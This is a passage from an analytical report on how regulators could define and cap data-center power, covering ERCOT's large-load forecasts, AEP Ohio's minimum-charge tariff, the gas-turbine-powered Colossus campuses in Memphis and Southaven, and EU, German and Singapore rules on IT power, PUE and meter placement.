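Only six of the 54 sites were AI data centers, and the curve that rises from 20% to 30% may include few of them or none. The curve covers only sites with at least 4.5 years of readings. Since the readings end in August 2025, those sites must have been connected by about the end of February 2021, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT. The 30% figure at 2,000 days comes from sites that were running by March 2020. The early part of each site's record therefore reflects the cloud computing and cryptocurrency mining of that time, even if the site is now used for something else.

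AI campuses will probably use more of their approved capacity. AI chips are expensive and lose value quickly, so an idle hall costs its owner more than a half-empty cloud data center would. The coefficients quoted earlier for AI training put average draw at 62 to 75% of nameplate power. However, some AI developers reserve power for several phases of construction at once, and a campus with approval for much more capacity than it has built would still use a small share of its approved power for a few years.

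A regulator who used the Texas ratio to enforce a cap could therefore approve far too much capacity. Suppose the regulator wants to hold total draw to 10 GW and assumes that sites peak at 45% of approved capacity. The regulator would then approve about 22 GW. If the new sites were AI campuses that peaked at 80%, they would draw almost 18 GW once they were full.

ERCOT can't ignore unused capacity either, because its customers may start using it. In June 2026 it identified four groups of large loads that could together drop more than 3,200 MW during a fault, enough to put the grid at risk. None of the groups was drawing enough power at the time to pass that level, but they could if every approved site grew to its full size.

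### Discounting requests or checking them

Grid planners have to turn the queue into a forecast, and ERCOT has tried two ways. In 2025 it used historical realization rates, which compare earlier projects' plans with their results. A 2023 state law requires ERCOT to start from utilities' own forecasts, including requests that a utility vouches for in a signed letter. Those forecasts added up to 218 GW of total demand by 2031. To match past experience, ERCOT moved projects back 180 days in its forecast and discounted certain large projects by 48% or 55%. After further adjustments, its figure for 2031 was 150 GW.

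A 55% discount would reduce a 1,000 MW request to 450 MW. But Courtney Hjaltman, a Texas utility commissioner, told ERCOT in June 2025 that she got different numbers when she applied its discounts herself. She asked to see its calculations, S&P Global reported. The commission still let ERCOT use the lower forecast for that year.

Using realization rates also means assuming that new projects will behave like old ones. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that ERCOT took its rates from projects due to start between 2022 and 2024 and applied them to projects due as late as 2032. The later projects have had less time to secure land, equipment and customers, so more of them are likely to fail. A rush of speculative requests makes the old rate even less reliable, because it comes from a queue with fewer speculators.

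Start dates affect the forecast almost as much as the number of projects that fail. The DNV team forecasts 14.7 GW of installed data center capacity in Texas in 2026. When the team moved start dates a year earlier wherever possible, the forecast rose to 30.7 GW. The two cases come within about 1 GW of each other by 2028 because they contain much the same projects.

Using the standard method, ERCOT forecast about 368 GW in April 2026, a figure few people in the industry found credible. ERCOT offered regulators a choice between applying historical realization rates again and counting the projects that Batch Zero classed as base load. It recommended the second, and the commission adopted it on June 18. Commissioners said it tied planning to actual numbers. With 65 GW eligible as base load in July and 25 GW undecided, the new large loads in the forecast could total up to 90 GW before the audit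 removes any.

Batch Zero counts only projects judged to be real, and counts them at their full approved power. It doesn't correct for real data centers that use less than they have approval for. If the 65 GW of base load followed the pattern in DNV's sample, the sites' individual peaks would add up to between 26 and 33 GW. A realization rate can correct for both unreal projects and unused power if it compares requested megawatts with metered ones, but it works only for a large group. A government might use it to estimate that half of all requested power will appear, but couldn't use it to predict which projects will account for that half.

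This makes the batch method better suited to a site threshold, where an official needs documents to support a decision about a particular project. Either method could predict growth for an aggregate ceiling. ERCOT has meters at the sites that are already running, so it doesn't need a forecast for them.

### Ohio's minimum charge

Texas has mostly tried to identify which power requests are real by asking for documents and deposits. In 2025, the utility AEP Ohio took a different approach, introducing a tariff that charges large new data centers for a minimum share of their contracted capacity, reportedly 85%, whether or not they use it.

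To see the effect on a bill, suppose a data center has a contract for 100 MW and its highest draw in a month is 40 MW, which is typical of the mature sites in the Texas sample. Assume, for illustration, that the minimum applies to a grid charge of $10 per kilowatt of peak demand, and that the customer pays for the electricity itself separately.

| Contract | Highest draw | Power billed | Monthly grid charge |
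|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW, no minimum | 40 MW | 40 MW | $400,000 |
| 100 MW, 85% minimum | 40 MW | 85 MW | $850,000 |
| 47 MW, 85% minimum | 40 MW | 40 MW | $400,000 |
| 100 MW, 85% minimum | 90 MW | 90 MW | $900,000 |

The minimum more than doubles the charge for the first data center, from $10 to $21.25 for each kilowatt it uses. The operator could avoid the increase by contracting for 47 MW, because 85% of 47 MW is 40 MW. If every customer responded this way, contracted capacity would exceed peak draw by no more than about 18%, compared with 150% in this example.

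The change would also affect which sites a power limit applies to. This data center is above a 75 MW threshold with a 100 MW contract and well below it with a 47 MW contract, even though its servers and meter readings are the same in both cases. If a government set a threshold on contracted capacity and later adopted a minimum charge, many sites might drop below the threshold without any reduction in computing.

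But not every customer would cut its contract. At the assumed price, the unused capacity costs $450,000 a month, or $5.4 million a year. That would be a serious expense for a speculator with no tenant, but a company that expects to fill the site with billions of dollars' worth of chips may consider it a reasonable price for being able to expand without queuing again. The charge is therefore better at removing speculators than at making rich companies reveal how much power they will use.

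Ireland's capacity charges haven't brought contracted power close to actual use either, though they may be too low, and Irish capacity is unusually hard to replace.

A minimum charge penalizes a customer for reserving too much power, but not for reserving 47 MW and then drawing 60 MW. Contracts would reliably indicate peak draw only if customers also had to pay for exceeding them, as they do in Ireland. Because a contract covers a site's peak, it would remain a poor guide to average draw under any tariff.

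### What the fall in Ohio can show

By February 2026, American Electric Power (AEP), the parent company of AEP Ohio, had halved its forecast of data center demand, according to a Utility Dive article by Ethan Howland that Rosenberg and colleagues cite. Manufacturers said the forecast was still inflated. The halving is only indirect evidence of how far requests fell after the tariff, because a forecast isn't a count of requests.

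Some of the demand that disappeared from AEP's forecast, about half of the total, was probably never real, since a developer with duplicate requests has a strong reason to drop the extra ones once each contract costs money. Serious developers could also have moved their projects to another utility or state, or decided to generate their own power. Those projects would disappear from AEP's forecast but still be built. AEP could also have lowered its forecast by changing how it counts uncertain projects, even if no developer changed its plans.

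A general loss of interest in data centers is a weaker explanation, because requests in Texas almost quadrupled during 2025 and more than doubled again by the following August. Some projects that left Ohio may have joined the Texas queue. If so, Ohio's forecast became more accurate partly because those projects moved to Texas, where they made the forecast less accurate.

AEP also owns a utility in Texas, where its requirements are broadly similar. Customers must show that they can pay, control their site and fund construction up front, and must disclose overlapping requests. Even with these conditions, AEP Texas had 41 GW of contracted additions through 2030, 88% of it for data centers and cryptocurrency mines, according to Data Center Frontier. That is nearly seven times the record peaks of all the large sites operating on the ERCOT grid in April, so the contracted total can still be large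 after customers are screened.

Other utilities are trying similar charges. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reports that public opposition, changing state policies and the way utilities make their profits complicate the effort. Regulated utilities usually earn a return on what they build, which gives them a reason to accept high forecasts.

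An auditor could test how well the Ohio charge works by comparing contracts with meter readings, both of which AEP Ohio has. If the tariff makes contracts more accurate, customers who signed under it should use a larger share of their contracted capacity than earlier customers did after the same length of time. The auditor could also use the kind of ownership records that Texas is now collecting to check whether the withdrawn projects appear in other utilities' queues. Neither test would require access to the data centers, but the first would take a few years because new sites need time to fill up.

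## Colossus: a campus that a grid-based cap would miss

ERCOT and AEP Ohio can check a customer's contract against its meter because the customer takes power from the grid. In mid-2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, one of the largest AI data centers in the world, took almost no power from the grid. It ran on gas turbines, so a cap on contracted capacity would have counted it as zero.

Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus 2 and the older, smaller Colossus 1, both in Memphis. SpaceX now owns xAI and has renamed it SpaceXAI. Both sites also serve outside customers, and Anthropic rents all the computing capacity at Colossus 1.

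### The two sites under each definition

Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reconstructs the power supply from utility documents and satellite images. In May 2025 the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), was supplying 150 MW to Colossus 1, and xAI had asked for another 150 MW. Cleanview later saw a second finished substation and concluded that the site now has 300 MW from the grid. It also counted 12 turbines of about 16.5 MW each in a May 2026 image of the site. At Colossus 2, it found about 1.3 GW of turbines and no utility power.

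Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and *Colossus 2* put the two sites' IT power in June 2026 at 340 MW and 946 MW, respectively. In the table, facility power is IT power multiplied by a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, and average draw is 62 to 75% of facility power, as in the earlier example of 50,000 chips.

| Definition | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted capacity | about 300 MW (May 2026) | none (May 2026); more than 100 MW approved (August 2026) |
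| Nameplate power of the turbines, spares included | 198 MW (May 2026) | about 1,300 MW (May 2026) |
| IT power | 340 MW (June 2026) | 946 MW (June 2026) |
| Facility power | 408–476 MW (June 2026) | 1,135–1,324 MW (June 2026) |
| Metered power, rough yearly average | 250–360 MW (at June 2026 size) | 700–990 MW (at June 2026 size) |

Colossus 1 would stay within a 500 MW limit under every definition in the table, while Colossus 2 would exceed it under every definition except contracted capacity.

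The 300 MW figure for Colossus 1 is doubtful. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), citing the Memphis Commercial Appeal, reports that as of August MLGW supplied less than 160 MW to the two Memphis campuses combined. With 160 MW from the grid and every turbine at full power, Colossus 1 would have 358 MW, too little to run 340 MW of IT equipment and its cooling at full load. Epoch AI also saw a third substation connected by February 2026, which fits 300 MW better, although a substation's size shows how much power it could carry, not how much the utility has agreed to deliver. Both figures could be right if 300 MW is the contracted amount and the sites were drawing less than 160 MW. The connection agreement would settle this, but outsiders have to infer its terms from photographs.

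### The disputed gigawatt

In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operating at 1 GW. Epoch AI estimated from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images that the site could cool about 350 MW. In its timeline, Epoch later put the site's IT power that January at 239 MW. Epoch's two estimates are compatible because a company can install cooling before the servers that need it.

The lower number comes from the filing that SpaceX made before it went public in June 2026. The filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors with "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power". A second cluster, of 110,000 newer GB300 processors, has 220 MW, and the next expansion was to add at least 220,000 more processors and over 400 MW. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the AI servers alone, without the switches and other IT equipment around them. Its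 totals match the filing's numbers multiplied by 1.14, the allowance it uses elsewhere for that equipment:

(210 + 220 + 400) × 1.14 = 946 MW.

So the 946 MW figure is less independent of the owner than it looks. Epoch AI used satellite images to judge when each cluster was ready and to check whether the total was plausible. By June the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW, 10% and 5% below 946 MW. That is decent agreement for satellite estimates, though the filing's "over 400" means the true figure could also be higher.

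More depends on what SpaceX meant by "compute power":

| Meaning of the 830 MW in the filing | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers only (Epoch AI's reading) | 946 MW | 1,135–1,324 MW |
| All IT equipment | 830 MW | 996–1,162 MW |
| The whole facility | 593–692 MW | 830 MW |

Epoch AI's reading is the most natural one because the phrase appears next to a count of processors, and the cooling and turbine estimates make the last row unlikely. But the site would exceed a legal limit of 900 MW of IT power only under the reading in the top row, so a regulator would need the company to define the term.

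None of the usual definitions gives 1 GW in January.

| Date | IT power | Facility power | Turbine nameplate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 239 MW | 287–335 MW | about 495 MW (late 2025) |
| April 2026 | 490 MW | 588–686 MW | rising |
| May–June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,135–1,324 MW | about 1,300 MW |
| February 2027 (forecast) | 1,531 MW | 1,837–2,143 MW | no estimate |

Measured by facility power, the claim came true between April and June. Musk may have been counting equipment that the company had ordered or planned. SpaceX's later reporting is also hard to reconcile with the January figure. According to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* (2026), the company had 1 GW of "nameplate compute" at the end of the first quarter and 1.4 GW at the end of the second. If those totals include Colossus 1, Colossus 2 alone was still well short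 of 1 GW in March. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power at the two sites total 1,286 MW for June, so SpaceX's 1.4 GW falls between the sites' combined IT power and their combined facility power. Musk's target for the end of 2027 uses yet another measure, 20 GW "at the power and cooling level".

The site has probably grown since June. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) describes a new building in Memphis that took about five months to construct and another planned just south of the state line.

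### A contract covers only one source of power

At any moment, the power a site uses is

grid imports + generator output + battery discharge − battery charging − exports.

A cap on contracted capacity limits only grid imports, so a company can generate the rest of its power itself or, like xAI, start with no grid power. xAI chose turbines because utilities had told it that a connection would take years, and such a cap would give other companies another reason to do the same.

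Large companies with good access to the grid are already buying their own generation. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that Microsoft signed contracts for over 5 GW of behind-the-meter nameplate capacity during the year, including 2.7 GW with the oil company Chevron. Google is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines at one campus and 900 MW of fuel cells in Wyoming.

A grid-based cap may soon detect Colossus 2. Hardiman reports in *SpaceXAI asks for more power* that in August SpaceXAI asked the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned utility that supplies the region, to serve the campus directly. TVA's board approved more than 100 MW on August 20. SpaceXAI will build the lines and transformers itself, so the timing is largely up to the company. On November 29 Musk wrote that a 500-kilovolt connection would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power". He gave no date for the power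 to start, and Voltgrid News had found no confirmation from TVA when it covered the post that day.

If Musk is right, the site's contracted capacity will go from zero to about 1,000 MW within a year or so. This could happen without SpaceXAI adding any servers, for instance if it replaced its turbines with grid power. A cap on contracted capacity would then count a huge data center as new, even though it had been running since October 2025.

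### What a turbine's rating leaves out

A regulator who tried to close the gap by adding up the turbines' nameplate ratings would overstate what the site can use. Manufacturers usually rate gas turbines for air at 15°C. Hot air is thinner, so on a summer afternoon in Mississippi a turbine takes in less of it and produces less power, just when the cooling equipment needs the most. Turbines also have to be shut down for maintenance, and a site with no grid connection has to keep some in reserve because no utility will make up the difference if one fails.

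If the 59 turbines Cleanview counted in May were all the same size, with four down for maintenance and two held as spares, the other 53 would have a combined rating of 1,168 MW. A 10% loss from heat would leave 1,051 MW, enough to run 751 MW of IT equipment at a peak PUE of 1.4, or 876 MW at 1.2. The 0.863 de-rating factor that Ireland's grid company applies to gas turbines gives a similar figure for dependable power, 1,122 MW of the 1,300 MW installed.

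The overstatement also varies by operator. A cautious operator buys more spares than a reckless one, so a nameplate cap would allow the reckless operator more computers.

### Counting the turbines

Before anyone can add up the ratings, somebody has to count the machines. Several parties tried at the power plant that supplies Colossus 2, in Southaven, Mississippi:

| Period | Turbines | Basis of the count |
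|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 27 | The number that the lawsuit says ran between August and December |
| April 2026 | 33 | Environmental groups' belief when they sued |
| Spring 2026 | 46 | The state regulator's count |
| Mid-May 2026 | 59 | Cleanview's count from satellite images |
| Peak, by July 2026 | 69 | Federal court documents and state records |

The last figure is from The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*. Most of the disagreement is probably due to timing, because new turbines kept arriving on trailers. By Cleanview's count, 19 arrived between March and May, which would raise the total from 27 to exactly 46. But within about two months, a plaintiff, a regulator and a satellite analyst were using counts of 33, 46 and 59, and anyone applying a rule based on the total would have had to choose one.

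The number of turbines doesn't determine their total capacity. The 27 turbines in late 2025 totaled about 495 MW, or 18 MW each, while the next 19 added about 500 MW, or 26 MW each. A satellite image shows the housings, so an analyst has to recognize the model to know its rating.

Air permits would have been a worse guide than the images. In March 2026 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality permitted 41 permanent turbines at Southaven: 17 of 16.5 MW, 16 of 35 MW and 8 of 50 MW, for a total of about 1,240 MW. Before that month, permits would have shown no turbines there, although hundreds of megawatts were running. Afterwards, the permitted total was close to the 1.3 GW that Cleanview saw in May, but only by coincidence. None of the 41 permitted turbines had arrived, and all 59 in the image were temporary machines without permits. The two groups together would have totaled about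 2.5 GW.

The temporary turbines had no permits because the Mississippi regulator considered them mobile, since they sat on trailers, and therefore exempt for up to a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the civil rights organization NAACP together with Earthjustice, argues that federal law makes them stationary because they can't move under their own power. The groups sued in April 2026, saying that the exhaust harms people who live nearby. The company's lawyers replied that the turbines were mobile and exempt, and that the NAACP had no right to sue. When the NAACP asked for an emergency shutdown in May, the company said that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. The Justice Department backed the company, citing AI innovation and national security, as Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*.

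On October 30 a federal judge let the case proceed and held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). She has not decided whether the company broke the law. SpaceXAI had already agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines, which it expects to take about a year (Campbell, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*, 2026). It had removed 11 by the end of August. In November the state's permit board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines (Illan Ireland, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, 2026).

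A power cap that exempted "temporary" or "mobile" generation would invite the same argument. During that first year, the exemption would have covered Colossus 2's entire power supply.

### What batteries add

Both sites also have large banks of Tesla Megapack batteries. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counts 720 in a satellite image from July 2026. By November workers were installing 5.9 GWh of storage at Colossus 2, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. A full charge would run the whole site for about four and a half hours at 1,324 MW, the top of the range for facility power.

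Batteries can raise a site's peak power but not its average, because they don't generate electricity. A site with a 100 MW grid connection could run at 150 MW for eight hours by taking 400 MWh from its batteries, but it would then have to run at 75 MW for the other 16 hours to recharge them, ignoring losses. AI companies would gain little from this because they want their chips busy around the clock. Batteries are more useful for smoothing the rapid swings in power demand during AI training and for covering the minutes after a turbine fails, which lets the operator keep fewer spare turbines running.

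Adding battery megawatts to a site's other supply therefore overstates the power available continuously. In 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* described 150 MW from the grid and another 150 MW of batteries at Colossus 1. Together they could deliver 300 MW for a few hours, but only 150 MW continuously. A battery's power rating is also hard to judge from overhead images. Cleanview lists about 120 MW for 119 Megapacks at Colossus 1, while its figures for May 2025 list 324 MW for 168 Megapacks, nearly twice as much per unit.

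### Turbines in one state, computers in another

The Southaven plant sends its power over the state line to Memphis on medium-voltage cables. SemiAnalysis reports that Memphis residents and officials had been objecting to turbines, and that the local chamber of commerce had said none would go in the city. xAI bought a former Duke Energy plant just across the border, and Mississippi let it run turbines there for up to 12 months without a permit.

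Colossus 2 would have complied with a Tennessee cap on either contracted capacity or in-state generation, even though most of its computers are in Memphis. Mississippi could have counted the turbines, but a Mississippi limit on data center size would have applied only to the part of the campus in that state. The campus also includes a former warehouse in Southaven, Mississippi, so its computers are split between the two states.

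A rule could treat the pieces as one campus if they have the same owner. MZX Tech, a SpaceXAI affiliate, owns the land under Colossus 2 in Memphis, the power plant and another 104 acres in Southaven, so that rule would work here. But another developer could avoid it by buying power from an independent company with a plant next door. A rule based on physical connection would be harder to avoid, because cables have to run from the generators to the computers no matter who owns them. Either rule would need legal force in both states, which in practice means federal law or an agreement between the states.

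### Capping supply from every source

The obvious fix is to count all the power a site can obtain from any source. The simplest version adds contracted capacity to the generators' nameplate power. The table applies this sum to both sites, and then to Colossus 2 with the 1 GW grid link that Musk described, assuming the same turbines and computers as in mid-2026.

| What the cap counts | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2, mid-2026 | Colossus 2 with a 1 GW grid link |
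|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted capacity | 300 MW | 0 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Contract plus turbine nameplate | 498 MW | 1,300 MW | 2,300 MW |
| Contract plus turbines de-rated to 86.3% | 471 MW | 1,122 MW | 2,122 MW |
| Facility power, for comparison | 408–476 MW | 1,135–1,324 MW | 1,135–1,324 MW |

For mid-2026 the sums are close to facility power. With a grid link they are far too high, because SpaceXAI could keep the turbines only as a backup and the cap would still count both supplies in full. An ordinary data center with a 60 MW contract and 60 MW of emergency diesel generators would likewise count as 120 MW and break a 100 MW limit, although it never needs more than 60 MW.

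Exempting backup generators would solve that but create a loophole, since an operator could call its turbines backup generators. The rule would have to define backup by use, for example as generators that run for less than 100 hours a year, and someone would have to check the hours.

Metering avoids the double counting. An inspector could meter every generator and grid connection, or the cables that feed the data halls and their cooling equipment. Metering the cables has a large advantage, because the reading is the same whether the power comes from TVA, a turbine on a trailer or a battery, so nobody has to count turbines or decide whether they are mobile. A cap on supply from all sources then becomes, in effect, a cap on metered facility power.

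The weak point is that no outside supplier meters the electricity SpaceXAI generates itself, so a government would need sealed meters and the right to inspect them. Gas bills offer a partial check. Suppose they show that the turbines burned gas at an average rate of 2,600 MW of heat. At 35% efficiency, the turbines would have produced 910 MW of electricity, but if the efficiency could be anywhere from 30% to 40%, the output could be anywhere from 780 to 1,040 MW. That range is narrow enough to expose a site that reports 100 MW, but too wide to show whether this one exceeded a 900 MW limit.

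Meters also don't show how much power a building still under construction will use. Colossus 2 went from 239 MW of IT power to 946 MW in about five months, so a regulator who waited for a year of readings would have learned of the growth long after the computers were running. A cap meant to stop a site from growing too large would need to limit equipment as well as metered power.

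## The European Union, Germany and Singapore: counting IT power and overhead

Meters on every supply line at Colossus 2 would measure its facility power, which includes cooling. A government that wants to limit computing might prefer to count only IT power. The European Union, Germany and Singapore each handle this choice differently. Their rules don't cap AI, but their drafters had to decide what counts as IT equipment, where the meters go and how to treat a half-empty building, as would anyone drafting a power cap.

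### Three ways to state a site's size

In the EU, operators must report to a European database if their data center has an "installed information technology power demand" of at least 500 kilowatts (kW). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) defines this as the sum of the nominal power demand of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms. It is therefore a nameplate figure for the IT equipment alone, which includes servers that are never switched on and excludes chillers, UPS units and generators. The threshold is very low by AI standards. At 1.74 kW of IT power for each 1 kW accelerator, as in the earlier example, 500 kW is enough for about 290 chips.

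Germany's Energy Efficiency Act defines a data center by its electrical connection, as a structure or group of structures with a non-redundant rated connected power of at least 300 kW (quoted in a guide for operators by the industry association Bitkom, 2024). Bitkom interprets this as the maximum power that operation requires, so a second power path that only takes over after a failure shouldn't count.

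The German wording is less clear about whether cooling counts. The 300 kW figure appears twice, once after the IT equipment and once after the power and cooling systems, and it isn't obvious whether the two are counted together. If cooling counts, a site with a peak PUE of 1.4 reaches the threshold with 214 kW of IT power, and a site at 1.2 reaches it with 250 kW. If only the IT equipment counts, both sites need 300 kW of IT power. LobbyControl, a campaign group, cites an environmental group's estimate that even at 300 kW, the Act's efficiency duties apply to fewer than 1% of German data centers.

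Singapore awards new capacity through competitions. The country's Economic Development Board (EDB) offered at least 200 MW of "DC capacity" in its fact sheet *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025). In August 2026, EDB and its partner agency provisionally awarded 200 MW to four operators, an average of 50 MW each (EDB, *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre*, 2026). Applicants had to promise a PUE of 1.25 or better at 100% IT load, according to the law firm Withers.

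"DC capacity" could mean IT power or facility power. If the 200 MW is IT power, the four sites may need up to 250 MW in total at full load. If it is facility power, a PUE of 1.25 leaves 160 MW for IT equipment. The 40 MW difference in IT power would run about 23,000 of the chips in the earlier example.

Singapore's figure is an amount to share out, so it has no direct counterpart in the European thresholds. Those two can disagree about the same building:

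| Site | Rated power of installed IT | Connected power, spares excluded | German Act (300 kW) | EU reporting duty (500 kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small site with two full power paths | 200 kW | 280 kW | No | No |
| Medium site | 400 kW | 480 kW | Yes | No |
| Larger site | 600 kW | 720 kW | Yes | Yes |
| Servers that never approach their ratings | 520 kW | 290 kW | No | Yes |

The first site would have 560 kW of connected power if its second path counted. The last site is unusual but possible. Its servers are rated at 520 kW in total but together draw at most 240 kW, so its owner built a connection smaller than their total rating.

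The medium site may soon drop out of the German rules. According to GDA (2026), a data center association's position paper, an April draft amendment would replace the 300 kW connection test with 500 kW of installed IT power, in line with the EU. The cabinet took up the bill in June, and *Bitkom zur Novelle des Energieeffizienzgesetzes* (2026) reports a first debate in parliament in September. It was still a government plan on October 23, when Burtscher (2026), in *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, accused the government of giving in to large technology companies. Industry argues that the German rules go far beyond what EU law requires. A 100 MW campus exceeds either threshold, but the switch from connected power to IT power would affect it if a future cap borrowed the definition.

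The internet industry association eco objected to the connection test when the original Act was still a bill, because rated connected power doesn't depend on consumption. A site that averages 60 kW and one that averages 250 kW can have the same 300 kW connection. The objection is correct, but it also applies to installed IT power. It matters less for a cap than for an efficiency law, because a regulator can read a rating before a site opens but has to wait for consumption data.

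### Growing sites, half-full halls and shared campuses

The EU figure has some features that would cause trouble in a cap. If installed IT power changes during the year, the operator reports a weighted average. Suppose a European site grew as Colossus 2 did in 2026, with 239 MW of IT power until the end of March, 490 MW in April and May, and 946 MW from June. Its figure for the year would be

(3 × 239 + 2 × 490 + 7 × 946) ÷ 12 ≈ 693 MW.

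Operators report each calendar year's data by May 15 of the following year, so the 693 MW figure would enter the database in May 2027. The full 946 MW would first appear in May 2028, almost two years after the site reached it. A cap would require the highest value during the year, reported sooner.

An operator who can't determine the installed figure may report the "rated information technology load" instead. This is the most IT load that the building's power and cooling systems can support at the promised reliability. Colocation companies may need this option because they don't always know what their customers have installed. A hall built for 100 MW but half full of servers has 50 MW of installed IT power and 100 MW of rated load. Installed power can also exceed rated load, since an owner who knows that servers rarely peak together may fill the same hall with equipment rated at 120 MW in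 total. Operators must say which figure they used, but a cap that accepted either would let them report the lower one.

The aggregation rule is also loose. A data center may be a group of structures, but on a campus that houses several data centers, each one reports separately. Two adjacent 300 kW data centers would therefore be exempt from the EU reporting duty, while a single 600 kW data center spread over two buildings would have to report. Under a 100 MW cap with the same rule, a developer could call six neighboring 90 MW halls six data centers and put 540 MW on one campus. Ireland's grid company forbids such splitting in its connection policy.

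### What a limit on facility power rewards

The choice between IT power and facility power decides who benefits from efficient cooling:

| PUE | IT power allowed by a 100 MW facility cap | Facility power allowed by a 100 MW IT cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 91 MW | 110 MW |
| 1.2 | 83 MW | 120 MW |
| 1.5 | 67 MW | 150 MW |
| 1.6 | 63 MW | 160 MW |

Under the facility cap, a site with a PUE of 1.1 can run about 52,000 of the chips in the earlier example, and a site with a PUE of 1.5 can run about 38,000. Cool climates have an advantage because operators there can use outside air or water for cooling for much of the year. Under the IT cap, both sites can run the same number of chips, but the less efficient one draws more electricity.

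Whether this is unfair depends on the purpose of the limit. A megawatt of cooling burdens a grid company as much as a megawatt of computing, so a facility cap treats the two sites correctly for that purpose. In a treaty on AI computing, the same cap would allow a site in Finland 36% more computing than a site in a hot country with a PUE of 1.5, a difference unrelated to AI risk.

A facility cap also allows computing to grow as cooling improves. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (draft, March 2026) puts the average PUE in Europe at 1.6 and the best achievable average at 1.2. It calculates that going from 1.6 to 1.2 would cut a data center's electricity use by 25%. Under a binding facility cap, the operator would more likely use the same amount of electricity and install 33% more IT equipment. This growth is limited because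 PUE can't fall below 1. A site already at 1.1 can gain at most another 10% this way, far less than better chips can add in a single year.

A cap on IT power does not prevent wasteful overhead. Singapore's PUE condition would fill that gap if its megawatts are IT megawatts. Germany has a separate PUE limit. MyBusinessFuture's *EnEfG and AI Power* lists a limit of 1.2 for new data centers from July 2026 and a requirement that existing ones reach 1.5.

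### Where the meters go

PUE is a ratio of two meter readings, so the position of both meters matters. The European Commission's 2024 regulation requires total energy to be measured at the input to the data center, ahead of the switchgear that transfers the load between supplies. The measurement must cover the main supply, the secondary supply and every additional one, including backup generators. A similar arrangement would have worked at Colossus 2.

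For IT energy, the regulation names the UPS. A data center without one can measure at the power distribution units, the cabinets that divide the supply among the racks, or at a point that the operator specifies. Each point gives a different result because some power turns into heat between one and the next. Suppose a site draws 120 MW in total and 100 MW reaches its racks:

| Position of the IT meter | Reading | PUE | Class on the EU label |
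|---|---|---|---|
| UPS input | 105 MW | 1.14 | A |
| UPS output | 102 MW | 1.18 | B |
| Racks | 100 MW | 1.20 | B |

The classes come from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), the March draft of a labeling scheme that grades data centers from A (a PUE of 1.15 or less) to G (above 1.9). An operator who measured IT power at the UPS input instead of the output would move up a class without changing any equipment.

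A revised draft in July moved the IT meter to the racks. This raises the PUE, from 1.18 to 1.20 in this example, because a meter closer to the servers leaves out more of the power lost on the way and so gives a lower IT reading. In *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), the law firm Linklaters wrongly expects the change to improve PUE values. The rack position is still better for a regulator who wants to know how much power the computers use.

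The EU's total can also be lower than the power a site draws. Some data centers sell their waste heat to a district heating network and use heat pumps to raise its temperature first. Both 2026 drafts let the operator subtract the heat pumps' energy. If the pumps use 4 MW of the 120 MW, the reported total is 116 MW and the PUE falls from 1.20 to 1.16. That is a reasonable reward for reusing heat, but a regulator who took facility power from the same report would understate it by 4 MW.

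The other concerns cogeneration plants, which produce electricity and useful heat together. The 2024 regulation counts the plant's fuel input if the plant is inside the data center's boundary, and its electricity and heat output if it is outside. An internal plant with an electrical efficiency of 40% would burn 300 MW of fuel to supply 120 MW of electricity, and the site would report a PUE of 3.0. Moving the boundary to exclude the plant would reduce the reported energy by more than half if the site took little of the heat. A cap would have to count electricity alone to avoid this.

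### Weather and half-empty buildings

PUE changes with the weather even when the computers do the same work all year. A site with a steady 100 MW of IT power might have a PUE of 1.1 in January, 1.3 in July and 1.2 on average. It would then draw 110 MW in January and 130 MW in July. An inspector who divided each reading by the yearly average PUE would get 92 MW of IT power in January and 108 MW in July instead of 100 MW. The site would comply with a 120 MW cap on average facility power but break a 120 MW cap on peak power. To meet the peak cap, its operator would have to cut IT power to 92 MW in July.

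An inspector can avoid the first error by using a PUE from the same hours as the power reading. The second is a policy choice, and it matters more in places with hot summers and cold winters than in Singapore, where the temperature hardly changes through the year.

*EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026) gives a technology industry association's response to the EU labels. The complaint about geography has some basis, because the March draft sets the same class limits for Spain as for Sweden. However, each label does show how hot the site's location is, and a common explanatory document describes how climate affects PUE.

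The amount of IT equipment in use can change PUE even more. Some overhead, such as lighting and the standing losses of transformers, hardly falls when servers are idle. Suppose a site has 10 MW of fixed overhead and another 0.1 MW for each megawatt of IT power:

| IT power in use | Overhead | Facility power | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 20 MW | 120 MW | 1.20 |
| 50 MW | 15 MW | 65 MW | 1.30 |
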